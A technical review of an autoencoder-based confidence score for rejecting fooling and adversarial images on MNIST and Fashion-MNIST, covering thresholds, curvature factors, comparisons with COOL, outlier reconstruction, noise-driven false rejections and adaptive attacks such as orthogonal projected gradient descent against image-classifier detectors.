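For the MNIST fooling tests, Spigler used α = 20 with a threshold of 0.9 and α = 3 with a threshold of 0.99. An input with p = 1 therefore passes under these conditions:

- With α = 20 and τ = 0.9, the residual can be up to (784/20) · ln(1/0.9) = 39.2 × 0.1054, or about 4.13.
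- With α = 3 and τ = 0.99, it can be up to (784/3) · ln(1/0.99) = 261.3 × 0.01005, or about 2.63.

Spread evenly over the image, these residuals would change each pixel by 0.15 and 0.09 respectively. Both limits are larger than Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation of 2.05, but smaller than the training noise, which has a typical length of 5.6. If the autoencoder removes all the noise from a noisy training digit, the residual is also about 5.6 long, so the system would reject most of the noisy images the autoencoder was trained on.

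These limits follow the formula in Spigler's preprint, a peer-reviewed version of which appeared in an IEEE journal in 2019. The preprint's formula uses the length of the residual without squaring it. This matters when reimplementing the score, because many autoencoder programs report squared error. With a squared length and the same constants, the limits would be 2.03 and 1.62.

The tests also used different values of α, 20 at the 0.9 threshold and 3 at 0.99, so they don't show how a single detector behaves at two thresholds. If Spigler had kept α = 20 and raised the threshold to 0.99, the limit on the residual's length would have dropped from 4.13 to 0.39, which might have excluded most genuine digits. With α = 3 and a threshold of 0.9, the limit would have been 27.5. Almost everything would have passed, because the longest possible residual is 28, for an image in which every pixel changes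 from black to white or from white to black.

The table below shows why the score makes a poor probability on MNIST. It assumes a curvature factor of 1.

| Residual length | Score with α = 20 | Score with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.996 |
| 2.63 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| 4.13 | 0.900 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.775 | 0.962 |
| 28 (the maximum) | 0.490 | 0.898 |

With α = 3, the residual alone can never bring the score below about 0.90. A system that rejected inputs at random with probability 1 − c(x) would therefore reject even the most extreme image only about 10% of the time. With a fixed threshold of 0.99, the system would instead reject every input whose residual is longer than 2.63. The score is thus useful for rejection only with the threshold for which the designer chose α.

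Dividing by D gives larger images higher scores for the same typical error per value, because the length of the residual grows only with the square root of D. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. With α = 20 and a threshold of 0.9, it could have a typical error of 0.29 per value and still be accepted, about twice as much as an MNIST image. A designer who moves the score to a new dataset has to choose α again, even if the new autoencoder is just as accurate.

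The product rule also accounts for the classifier's uncertainty. With α = 20 and τ = 0.9, a top class probability of 0.99 lowers the residual limit from 4.13 to 3.74, and a probability of 0.95 lowers it to 2.12. If the probability is below 0.9, the system rejects the input even when the reconstruction is perfect. A single threshold therefore handles both ambiguity and novelty, as Hendrickx and colleagues use those terms. But a rejection does not show which of them caused it, and an attacker who raises the class probability can get a somewhat larger residual accepted.

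### Rejecting by a percentile of clean errors

A simpler rule applies a cut-off directly to the reconstruction error and rejects any input whose error exceeds it. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) uses this rule for its detectors. To choose the cut-off, the defender computes the reconstruction errors of clean images that the autoencoder did not train on, then picks the lowest value that rejects no more than a fixed share of them.

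On MNIST, Meng set aside 5,000 images, so the 0.1% limit per detector was five images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limit for the reconstruction-error detector was 0.5%, or 25 of 5,000 images.

The cut-off adapts to the number of pixels, the noise level and the quality of the autoencoder, so the designer doesn't need α. It also works with errors that can't be interpreted as a log-density gradient. Meng added noise when training the CIFAR-10 autoencoder, but the listed MNIST settings use a small penalty on the weights instead. The percentile rule applies to both, because it only requires clean images to have smaller errors than the inputs the defender wants to reject.

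The designer can also choose how to measure the error. The usual measures raise each pixel difference to a power, and a higher exponent gives more weight to the largest differences. Meng found two measures sufficient in practice, the sum of the absolute pixel differences (L1) and the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). On MNIST, the system used one detector with each measure and rejected an image if either detector did. Together the detectors could reject at most 0.2% of the clean images set aside, and fewer if some images exceeded both cut-offs.

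A cut-off this strict depends on very few images. If five of 5,000 clean images exceed it, the false rejection rate on new digits could plausibly be between about 0.03% and 0.2%. That range assumes that new images come from the same source as the ones set aside. If users submit digits from a different scanner, the reconstruction errors may all rise, which would also raise the false rejection rate.

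The percentile rule ignores the class probabilities, so an ambiguous digit with a small reconstruction error may pass even when the classifier is nearly undecided. Refusing such inputs requires a second threshold, on the classifier's confidence. The rule also uses the same cut-off for all classes, so if the autoencoder reconstructs 1s more accurately than 8s, the system will refuse more genuine 8s than 1s.

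For inputs with p = 1 and a curvature factor of 1, both rules accept residuals up to a fixed length, so a designer who prefers Spigler's score can use a percentile to choose α. Setting α = D · ln(1/τ)/t, where t is the cut-off from the clean images, makes the product rule reject at the same length. On MNIST, t = 3 and a threshold of 0.9 would give an α of about 27.5. The designer then has approximate control of the false rejection rate, though the class probabilities and the curvature factor can still cause further rejections.

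### The curvature factor in 784 dimensions

The curvature factor works at the false zeros of the rings, but a calculation for the ideal denoiser shows that it can fail at false zeros between images.

If the digits lay on a surface of 15 dimensions, for example, about 15 of the Jacobian's 784 eigenvalues would be close to 1 and the others could be close to 0. The average would then be about 0.02 and γ about −0.98. The curvature factor correctly equals 1 for this γ, but γ could become positive only if a large positive curvature in one direction outweighed hundreds of negative ones.

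We can work out exactly how large it has to be. Differentiating the weighted average that gives the ideal r(x) shows that the Jacobian equals the covariance matrix of the possible clean images divided by σ². The sum of its diagonal is therefore V(x)/σ², where V(x) is the average squared distance between the possible clean images and r(x), with the same weights. This gives

γ(x) = V(x)/(Dσ²) − 1

The curvature factor can therefore lower the score only when V(x) is greater than Dσ². This means the possible originals must be spread around their average by more than the typical length of the training noise, σ√D, which is 5.6 on MNIST.

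At the midpoint between two isolated data points a distance 2a apart, each point is a distance a from the average, so V = a² and

γ = a²/(σ²D) − 1

For the one-dimensional example with points at −1 and +1 and σ = 0.5, γ is 1/0.25 − 1 = 3. Even with β = 1, the curvature factor would be 0.05. On MNIST, γ is negative when a is below 5.6. The table below uses Spigler's MNIST values, σ = 0.2 and β = 10.

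| Distance between the two images | Eigenvalue along the line joining them | γ at the midpoint | Curvature factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 225 | −0.71 | 1 |
| 10 | 625 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 12 | 900 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 14 | 1,225 | 0.56 | 0.004 |

In the second row, if the input moves slightly from the midpoint towards one of the images, the reconstruction moves 625 times as far. The density has an extremely steep trough at the midpoint, but the other 783 eigenvalues are zero, so the average over all 784 is only 0.80 and γ is negative. The residual is also zero, so the midpoint gets the highest possible score, 1.

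Two MNIST images are more than 11.2 apart only if they differ by the equivalent of at least 126 pixels changing from black to white. Two digits made of thin, partly overlapping strokes can easily differ by less, in which case the curvature factor would miss the trough between them.

The practical effect depends on the residual limit as well. With α = 20, a threshold of 0.9 and a class probability of 1, there are three ranges for a pair of isolated images:

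- If the images are less than 8.3 apart, the system accepts every point on the line between them. No point on that line has a residual longer than half the distance, which is below the limit of 4.13.
- If they are between 8.3 and 11.2 apart, the residual rises above the limit on each side of the midpoint but vanishes at the midpoint itself. The curvature factor should make the system refuse the midpoint, but it equals 1, so the system accepts it.
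- If they are more than about 11.2 apart, the curvature factor works as intended and the system refuses the midpoint.

For images 10 apart, the falsely accepted region around the midpoint extends only about 0.01 in each direction along the line between them. These figures are for an ideal denoiser, and the region could be wider in a trained network whose output changes less abruptly. If the two images belong to different classes, the class probability at the midpoint may also be well below 1, so the product rule can reject the input even when the curvature factor doesn't lower the score. The class probability doesn't provide this safeguard when both images show the same digit.

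Less noise would make the curvature factor more sensitive. Spigler used σ = 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, which has the same number of pixels. With that σ, γ at the midpoint between two images becomes positive once the images are more than 5.6 apart. But less noise also narrows the region that training covers, which could make the residual less reliable.

A larger β would not help, because β has no effect on the factor when γ is negative. When γ is positive, the MNIST setting of β = 10 already makes the factor close to a yes-or-no test. With a perfect reconstruction and a class probability of 1, an input fails the 0.9 threshold once γ exceeds 0.011, and the 0.99 threshold once it exceeds 0.001. Small errors in a trained network's Jacobian could push γ past these values on a genuine image. Spigler warns that the curvature factor can lower the scores of valid samples.

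One possible fix is to use the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian instead of the average. It is 625 at the midpoint between two images 10 apart, but at most about 1 near a flat data surface. This test would detect a trough in a single direction, regardless of the number of other directions. But it might also reject more genuine digits, because a trained network could easily amplify small changes in at least one of 784 directions. A designer would have to measure the false rejection rate before relying on it.

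Spigler wrote that false zeros may be a limited problem if the rings are a good example of the dynamics on more complex data. They are not a good example for the curvature factor, because the rings lie in two dimensions, where a strong trough in one direction has to outweigh only one other direction.

### What the Jacobian costs

The residual needs one pass through the autoencoder, but the curvature factor γ needs 784 derivatives on MNIST, one for each pixel. In a single backward pass, standard software can compute the derivatives of one output pixel with respect to all the input pixels, but γ uses only the derivative with respect to the same pixel. A straightforward program therefore makes 784 backward passes per image, or 7.84 million for the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. Running many of them in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels would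 need about 150,000 backward passes.

Small networks allow a shortcut. Alain and Bengio's spiral autoencoder has one hidden layer, with r(x) = c + V tanh(b + Wx), where W and V are the encoder's and decoder's weights and b and c are biases. If hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j, the diagonal entries are

∂rᵢ/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ (1 − hⱼ²) Wⱼᵢ

Computing all of them takes about as much work as an ordinary pass through the network. In general, deeper networks have no formula that takes so little computation.

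A program can also estimate the sum of the diagonal without computing each entry. It draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes the product of the Jacobian J and v in one pass, and then computes vᵀJv. On average this equals the sum of the diagonal, but a single estimate can be far off, particularly where one eigenvalue dominates. At the midpoint between two images 14 apart, the true sum is 1,225, above the 784 needed for a positive γ. If the two images differ across many pixels, a single random vector gives an estimate below 784 about 58% of the time, and the program then misses the trough. Averaging over 20 vectors reduces this to about 11% but takes 20 times the computation.

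The system can save some of this work by computing the residual first. The curvature factor is never above 1, so it cannot raise the score of an input that already fails the threshold, and the system can skip that input's Jacobian. This saves little in ordinary use, because most inputs are genuine and pass the residual test.

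## How well does the score work when nobody targets it?

Spigler tested the score on images optimised to fool the classifier, on classes left out of training, and on problems with a single training class. In the main tests, nobody tried to defeat the score itself. On MNIST, the score blocked every fooling image with little loss of correct answers. On Fashion-MNIST, it also blocked every fooling image but rejected many genuine pictures of clothing. COOL, the rival network from Kardan and Stanley, blocked every fooling image there too and kept more of its correct answers.

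### The fooling test

The attack, from Kardan and Stanley, uses a small network called the fooling generator to turn a fixed random input into an image. Spigler's generator had a single layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs, one for each pixel, and a sigmoid function kept every pixel between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusted the generator's weights to raise the classifier's probability for a chosen class, such as the digit 3. A trial succeeded if the image reached the confidence threshold within 10,000 updates. Each network under attack faced 200 trials, with 20 random inputs for each of the ten classes.

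The gradients came from the class probabilities pₖ(x) before these were multiplied by the confidence score c(x). The program used the score only to check whether an image had passed the threshold. This makes the attack oblivious, because the generator received no information about how to shorten the residual.

Spigler compared three versions of the same convolutional network, each with between 1.31 and 1.35 million weights: a plain one, one with a COOL output layer, and one with a decoder for the confidence score. Each cell below gives the share of trials that fooled the network, followed by the network's thresholded accuracy.

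| Dataset and threshold | Plain network | COOL | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 90% | 100%, 99.23% | 34.5%, 98.1% | 0%, 98.11% |
| MNIST, 99% | 99%, 99% | 4.5%, 93.54% | 0%, 96.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 90% | 100%, 90.91% | 0%, 87% | 0%, 77.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 99% | 30.5%, 89.27% | 0%, 65.3% | 0%, 64.87% |

On MNIST at the 90% threshold, the generator needed an average of 64 updates to fool the plain network. It never fooled the autoencoder model, which had about the same thresholded accuracy as COOL. The generator also failed in all 200 trials against a second autoencoder model, whose decoder had its own weights. This model's thresholded accuracy on genuine digits was slightly higher, at 98.41%.

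If the trials were independent, zero successes in 200 would still be compatible with a true fooling rate of up to about 1.5%. All 200 trials targeted the same trained network, so they are weaker evidence of how another network with the same design would do.

The result is also easy to explain, because the generator was not optimised to keep the border of the image black, as it is in most digits. At the 90% threshold, the system rejects any image with a residual longer than 4.13. If the autoencoder turns grey pixels of brightness 0.5 back to black, about 70 of them are enough to exceed this limit. The test therefore shows that images optimised only for the classifier seldom resemble digits. When Spigler aimed the generator at the scaled output instead, it fooled the model in 1% of trials.

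### How COOL works

COOL (competitive overcomplete output layer) changes only the classifier's last layer, so it needs no autoencoder. Each class gets several output units, ten in Spigler's tests, and a single softmax covers the units of all the classes. For a training image of a 3, each of the ten units for "3" has a target of 0.1. To classify a new image, the network multiplies each class's ten outputs and rescales the product so that ten outputs of 0.1 give a confidence of 1.

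The product falls quickly when the units' outputs differ. If five units output 0.15 and the other five output 0.05, the outputs still add up to 1, but the confidence is (1.5 × 0.5)⁵, or about 0.24. Training pushes the units toward equal outputs on the training images. On other inputs their outputs can differ, because the units start from different random weights and the softmax makes them compete for a fixed total. Kardan and Stanley argue that this competition stops the units from becoming copies of one another, so that they all respond strongly only near the training data.

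COOL's results depend heavily on the details of the test. Kardan and Stanley reported that the generator fooled COOL in 47% of 200 trials at the 99% threshold, compared with 4.5% in Spigler's test. Spigler traced most of the difference to the hidden units. When he replaced the ReLU units with sigmoid units, which the original study used, COOL's fooling rate rose to 95.5%, slightly above the plain network's 91%, while the autoencoder model's rate stayed at zero.

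Spigler also repeated the MNIST test at the 90% threshold with the generator's learning rate 100 times larger. The plain network was now fooled after fewer than three updates on average, and COOL's fooling rate rose from 34.5% to 56.5%, but the attack still never fooled the autoencoder model. Against this kind of attack, the autoencoder's advantage on MNIST therefore depends less on the learning rate than COOL's exact fooling rate does. Spigler adds that COOL might have done better with more than ten units per class.

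### What the rejections cost

Without a threshold, the autoencoder model labelled 91.59% of the Fashion-MNIST test images correctly. With the 90% threshold, it accepted and correctly labelled 77.8%, so it rejected 13.8% of the images despite having the right label. It may also have rejected some of the 8.4% it would have labelled wrongly, so its false rejection rate was between 13.8% and 22.2%. The same calculation for MNIST gives a rate between 0.9% and 1.9%.

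COOL lost only 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at this threshold, and the generator never fooled it either. At the 99% threshold, both models kept about 65%. On this dataset, the fooling test gives no reason to prefer the autoencoder.

A likely cause of the loss at the 90% threshold is that the autoencoder reconstructs clothing less accurately than digits. Prints, folds and fabric textures contain more detail than pen strokes, and any detail the decoder misses lengthens the residual of a genuine image. The classifier's own uncertainty probably accounts for little of the loss, since the plain network lost only 0.7 points at the same threshold.

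The training settings may also have contributed. Spigler trained all the Fashion-MNIST models, but not the main MNIST models, with a strong penalty on large weights. In a separate test on MNIST, the same penalty reduced the autoencoder model's thresholded accuracy at 99% from 96.8% to 87.84%. The Fashion-MNIST results therefore reflect both the harder images and the penalty.

Spigler changed α from 20 to 2 as well as changing the threshold, which can explain the drop from 77.8% to 64.87%. For an image with a class probability of 1, the longest acceptable residual is 4.13 at the lower threshold and 3.94 at the higher one. If the class probability is 0.995, the limits are 3.9 and 2.0. A small fall in class probability therefore lowers the limit much more at the higher threshold, so many more images can be rejected even though the limit at a probability of 1 has hardly changed.

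A smaller α at the 90% threshold would have accepted more genuine clothing and might still have blocked all 200 fooling images. A fairer comparison with COOL would measure both systems' fooling rates after adjusting them to refuse the same share of genuine images.

### Classes left out of training

Fooling images are artificial, but a deployed classifier will more often meet ordinary pictures from classes it doesn't know. Spigler tested this by training each model on between one and ten of the classes in a dataset and then showing it test images from all ten. For each number of training classes, Spigler averaged the results over ten random choices of classes. The test measures the share of unknown classes by its openness:

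openness = 1 − √(number of training classes / 10)

Openness is 0 when the model has trained on every class, 0.29 with five training classes, and 0.68 with one. A known image counted as correct if the model gave the right label with confidence above 99%. An unknown image counted as correctly rejected if the model's confidence was below 99%, or if the model assigned it to any class absent from training.

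The results are F-measures, which combine precision and recall into one number. Recall is the share of known images that the model accepts and labels correctly, and precision is the share of accepted images that are correct. The F-measure falls as openness increases, even if the model's acceptance rates for known and unknown images stay the same. Suppose a model correctly accepts 95% of known images and accepts 10% of unknown ones. With nine of ten equally large classes known, its F-measure is 0.97. With two known, the unknown images outnumber the known ones four to one, and the F-measure falls to 0.81.

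Spigler concludes that the autoencoder model did better than its competitors, but plots the results as curves without giving the values. The curves compare models at the same openness, so the changing proportion of unknown images does not affect the comparison.

In the one-class test, the extreme case, Spigler trained each model on a single class and tested how well it could distinguish that class from the other nine. For each class, Spigler plotted the share of its images accepted against the share of other images accepted as the threshold varied, then averaged the ten curves. The area under such a curve is the probability that a random image from the model's class scores higher than a random image from another class.

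| Model | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.964 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.952 |
| COOL | 0.753 |

Spigler ran the test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but reports only one set of areas under the curve, without naming the dataset. The test is the clearest evidence for the reconstruction score on natural inputs. A classifier trained on one class can minimise its loss by giving the same answer to every input, so the classifier contributes little to the ranking.

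For the same reason, the comparison puts COOL at a disadvantage, because its units can all agree on every input without increasing the training loss. Kardan and Stanley's one-class method avoids this by adding an image of random pixels as the only example of a second class, which Spigler did not do. Kardan and Stanley also used 80 units per class on MNIST instead of ten.

The more useful comparison is with the one-class support vector machine, an older method that fits a boundary around the training examples. The autoencoder ranked about 3.6% of pairs wrongly, against 4.8% for the support vector machine. This modest advantage may depend on the settings. Spigler used the weight penalty and more noise for the autoencoder in the one-class test on MNIST than in the fooling test, but lists only one configuration for the support vector machine.

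All these figures come from the January 2019 revision of Spigler's preprint. The abstract of the journal version, published in April 2019, lists the same three kinds of test on the same two datasets but gives no figures.

### Why some unfamiliar inputs reconstruct well

The one-class result shows that digits from unfamiliar classes usually reconstruct worse than familiar ones. However, training doesn't constrain the error on inputs far from the training data, so some of those inputs can also have low error. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls this failure "outlier reconstruction".

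In a linear autoencoder, that region can extend forever. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, build on work from the 1980s to show why. A linear autoencoder with a code of d numbers finds the d-dimensional plane that best fits the data, and projects every input onto it. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane, and the data are centred on zero, then

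r(x) = VVᵀx

Any input a on the plane equals Vc for some code c. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix, r(a) = VVᵀVc = Vc = a, so the autoencoder returns a exactly, however large c is. For example, if all the training data lie on the line between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the point (100, 100) has no reconstruction error.

ReLU networks can behave the same way, because they also become linear far from the data. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on sets of points in a plane and found regions of nearly perfect reconstruction well outside the data. In one case, the error there was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Sigmoid units level off at large inputs, which mostly prevented this. But when the data formed two clusters, a sigmoid network still had a band of low error between them.

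These were ordinary autoencoders, trained without noise. Training with noise helps only a little in detecting inputs that lie far out along the data surface. In the earlier Gaussian example with σ = 0.2, an input 10 units out along the surface has a residual of only 0.38. A displacement of about 0.39 at right angles to a very thin surface gives the same residual. The detector is therefore far less sensitive to inputs that continue the pattern of the data than to inputs that break it.

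An ideal denoiser for real images outputs only averages of clean images, so it could never return a distant outlier unchanged, but a trained network might.

Bouman and Heskes also found the problem in a convolutional autoencoder trained on MNIST. They reduced each image to two numbers, which let them decode a grid of points and measure how well the network reconstructed each resulting image. After training it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found an image that resembled none of the three but had a reconstruction error of only 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47. With a network trained on 0s and 1s, they found a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for the training images. A common explanation for the problem is that the network has simply learned to copy its input, but a code of two numbers is too small for that.

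The search was designed to find failures, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary unfamiliar images get through. Bouman and Heskes report that the problem depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and that the low-error regions could vanish after one pass through the training data and reappear after the next. One such region contained slanted 1s, which were genuine digits but rare in the training set. The ability to generalise lets an autoencoder accept unusual handwriting, but it can also make it accept things that aren't digits.

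An autoencoder can also reconstruct unfamiliar natural inputs well because they share features with the training data. Bouman and Heskes cite a 2021 paper by Havtorn and colleagues that proposes this explanation for a related kind of network. For example, a decoder that has learned to draw the short strokes and curves in digits can use many of them to draw a letter. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, likewise warns that expressive autoencoders can reconstruct such inputs well.

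One possible remedy is to restrict what the decoder can produce. *OCGAN* (Perera, Nallapati and Xiang, 2019) starts with a denoising autoencoder trained on one class and constrains its space of codes to represent only that class. An image from outside the class should then be reconstructed as a member of it, giving a large error. For existing autoencoders, Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the codes for strange images with low error before deployment. They suggest gradient descent for larger codes, where a grid search is impractical. Failing to find such an image doesn't prove that the detector has no gaps.

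### Why harmless noise causes false rejections

The opposite error occurs when a genuine image has a large residual because of noise that would not affect its label. A denoising autoencoder is particularly prone to this because any noise it removes adds to the residual.

On MNIST, a little noise can make the system reject a digit that a person could easily read. Suppose a clean digit has a residual of length 2.5, the system's limit is 4.13, and a camera adds independent noise to every pixel. If the autoencoder removes all the noise, a noise level of about 0.12 is enough to push the digit over the limit, even though the autoencoder was trained on noise of 0.2. A few faulty pixels can have the same effect. If the clean residual is 3.5, turning five black pixels white raises it to √(3.5² + 5), or about 4.15, which is also over the limit.

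*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) measured this effect in a system where a small device runs the first layers of an image classifier and sends the resulting features to a server. An attacker can replace the features in transit, but interference can also corrupt them. The detector was a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution. It was trained only on genuine features and flagged inputs with a high reconstruction error or an unusual encoding.

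Without interference, the detector caught 94.5% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of genuine inputs. When Yousefi and Debroy added bursts of interference, it caught 95.8% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 30.1% of genuine inputs. If 1% of all inputs were attacks, about 70% of the alarms would be correct without interference, but only about 3% would be correct with interference.

Most of these rejections were probably unnecessary. In a separate test of the classifier, moderate noise lowered its accuracy by 0.16 percentage points and severe noise by 0.57. Both settings corrupted 30% of the inputs. If the detection test used the same share, a false positive rate of 30.1% would mean the detector flagged nearly every noisy input.

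The detector worked on internal features instead of images, so the percentages don't apply to Spigler's score. But the cause does apply, because both methods add up squared errors, and a few large errors can dominate the sum. Other detectors that look for small irregularities can have similar trouble with image compression. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, smoothed each image with a filter and measured how much a deepfake detector's output changed. The change separated adversarial from clean images well at first, but the separation collapsed when the images were compressed at a JPEG quality setting of 70.

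A defender can reduce false rejections by setting the cut-off on images with realistic noise and compression, but this raises the limit on the residual, which gives attackers more room. Yousefi and Debroy instead gave their detector two more measurements, the median size of the errors across all features and their typical spread around that median. A few large spikes hardly change either one. Under moderate noise, this raised the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance, from 0.35–0.73, depending on the strength of the attack, to 0.82–0.86. Under extreme noise, it was only 0.47–0.69. The method also relies on the noise affecting only a few values, because camera noise that covers the whole image would raise the median too.

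## How does an attack target the score?

In Spigler's main tests, the score blocked every fooling image, but the attacker optimised only the class probability. An adaptive attacker works on the reconstruction error as well. To make an adversarial example, the attacker starts with a genuine image x and searches for an image x′ that meets three conditions:

- It is close enough to x that a person still sees the same digit.
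- The classifier gives it a wrong label, often a particular target label t.
- The system accepts it. Under a percentile rule, the error ‖r(x′) − x′‖ has to stay below the cut-off. Under Spigler's rule, the product c(x′) · pₜ(x′) has to reach the threshold τ.

For a fooling input, the attacker can ignore the first condition but needs an image that people don't recognise.

The usual attack on a classifier with no detector is projected gradient descent. The attacker defines a loss that is low when the classifier outputs the target label, computes how each pixel affects it, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the image is now outside the permitted region around x, the attacker moves it back to the edge, which is easy because the region has a simple shape. The attacker then repeats these steps. A detector complicates this because the set of images it accepts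 has no simple shape, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The attacker therefore has to treat the detector's output as a second loss and lower both.

With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the reconstruction error in one backward pass through the autoencoder. If J is the Jacobian of r and I is the identity matrix, then

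∇ ½‖r(x) − x‖² = (J − I)ᵀ (r(x) − x)

Near a flat data surface, an ideal denoiser removes almost all of a displacement perpendicular to the surface. J is then close to zero in that direction, and a step that lowers the error moves the image straight towards its reconstruction. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the surface at nearly a right angle, so the classifier's loss tends to move the image away from the surface, and the two gradients can conflict.

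Far from the surface, lowering the error can also lead to a false zero. In the earlier example with data at −1 and +1 and σ = 0.5, the error is largest at about 0.33 and falls on both sides. A search that starts at 0.4 and takes small steps ends at the data point. One that starts at 0.3 ends at the midpoint, where there is no data, even though the denoiser would move the starting point towards the data. In high dimensions, the range of starting points that lead to a false zero can be much narrower. For two isolated images 10 apart and σ = 0.2, it extends only 0.03 from the midpoint along the line between them.

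### Why accepted adversarial examples can exist

The score measures whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label is correct. An odd-looking but genuine 4 that is misclassified as a 9 may have a small reconstruction error, in which case the score would not lead to its rejection. Stutz and colleagues argue that adversarial examples on the data surface are ordinary errors of this kind. They produced one example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

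The score also limits only one number, the error. At any given image, the error rises fastest in one direction, and very small steps in the 783 directions at right angles to it don't change the error. The attacker can use whatever part of the classifier's gradient lies in those 783 directions. Even if the classifier's gradient and the error's gradient are strongly opposed, with a cosine of −0.9, that part has 44% of the classifier gradient's length. Larger steps do change the error, so the attacker's chances also depend on how much error the threshold allows.

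It allows quite a lot compared with the size of a typical perturbation. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) perturbed 1,000 MNIST images so that an undefended network would assign them randomly chosen wrong labels. The perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.64. (The average of 2.05 used earlier comes from a different test.) If an autoencoder returned the clean image exactly, the residual would be as long as the perturbation. The table compares this residual with Spigler's two MNIST settings.

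| | α = 20, τ = 0.9 | α = 3, τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest residual accepted | 4.13 | 2.63 |
| Confidence score for a residual of 1.64 | 0.959 | 0.994 |
| Class probability then needed | 0.938 | 0.996 |

A residual of 1.64 is within both limits. This is only a calculation, since nobody ran these perturbations through Spigler's network, and several things could change the result.

The class probability matters most. The search that produced the 1.64 figure could stop as soon as the target label was ahead, when the top two classes can be almost tied. Spigler's rule rejects such an image whatever its residual. The attacker therefore has to push the image further into the target class, which takes a longer perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for this, a margin by which the target class must lead. With α = 20, a perturbation twice as long, 3.28, would still pass if the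 class probability reached 0.979. With α = 3 it would fail, because it exceeds the limit of 2.63. A percentile rule on the error alone doesn't require a high class probability.

Imperfect reconstruction can help or hurt the attacker. A clean digit already has some residual because the autoencoder misses details of the handwriting, and this leaves less room for the perturbation. If the clean residual is at right angles to the perturbation, it can be up to 3.79 at the looser setting, or 2.06 at the stricter one, and still leave enough room. If the two point in the same direction, their lengths add, and these limits drop to 2.49 and 0.99. But an autoencoder that removes only half of the perturbation helps the attacker, because the removed half adds only 0.82 to the residual.

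A network can also reconstruct the wrong image without producing a long residual. Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN, a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations before classification, and made it amplify them instead. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the "cleaned" images were 5.8 from them. The mean residual could still be as short as 1.5 if the cleaned images lay just beyond the adversarial images in the same direction from the originals.

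The curvature factor γ probably wouldn't stop these examples, because it should equal 1 near genuine digits, though errors in a trained network's Jacobian might still lower some scores. An attacker could add γ to the loss, but computing it takes 784 backward passes. The attacker would need less computation to ignore γ during the search and discard any result that fails at the end.

### Lowering two losses at once

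The simplest approach is to add the two losses. If L(x′) is the classifier's loss for the target label and g(x′) is the detector's loss, the attacker minimises

L(x′) + λ g(x′)

where λ sets the weight of the detector. If λ is too small, the search produces images with the target label that the detector rejects. If it is too large, the images pass the detector but keep their original label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the search uses up the permitted change on a condition that the image already meets while another condition still fails.

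The range of useful weights can be narrow. Suppose that, in the plane containing both gradients, the classifier's gradient is a = (10, 0) and the detector's is b = (−0.8, 0.6). A small step against a + λb lowers both losses only if λ is between 8 and 12.5. If the classifier's gradient later shrinks to a tenth of its length and the detector's stays the same, the range becomes 0.8 to 1.25, so no single λ works at both points.

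Such changes are common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers, can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are almost tied, but 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier is confident. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner compute their loss from the inputs to the softmax, which vary much less than the probabilities.

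Bryniarski and colleagues avoid λ by working on one loss at a time. At each step, their selective method uses the classifier's loss if the image lacks the target label and the detector's loss if it has the label. The method doesn't work on a label the image already has, and the relative size of the gradients doesn't matter. But if the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes much of the one before.

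Orthogonal projected gradient descent reduces this problem. Before each step, the attacker removes the part of the chosen gradient that would affect the other loss:

- For a classifier step, use a − (a·b/‖b‖²) b, which is at right angles to the detector's gradient.
- For a detector step, use b − (a·b/‖a‖²) a, which is at right angles to the classifier's gradient.

The next table shows how much two steps of length 1 would change each loss in the example, if the gradients stayed the same. For the last two methods, it assumes one step on each loss.

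| Method | Change in classifier's loss | Change in detector's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | −20.0 | +1.5 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 10 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 20 | +8.9 | −1.8 |
| One loss at a time | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| One loss at a time, orthogonal steps | −6.0 | −0.6 |

The orthogonal steps make three times as much progress as the plain ones. A weighted sum with λ = 10 does slightly better, but the attacker would have to find that value and keep adjusting it. Orthogonal steps would fail if the gradients were exactly opposed, because removing the shared part would leave nothing. The attacker would then have to find another starting point or accept some loss of progress.

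Bryniarski and colleagues tested orthogonal steps on four published detectors for colour photographs, none of which uses an autoencoder, and tested the plain selective method on three of them. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01. It succeeded if the altered image received a randomly chosen wrong label and passed a detector that flagged 5% of clean images.

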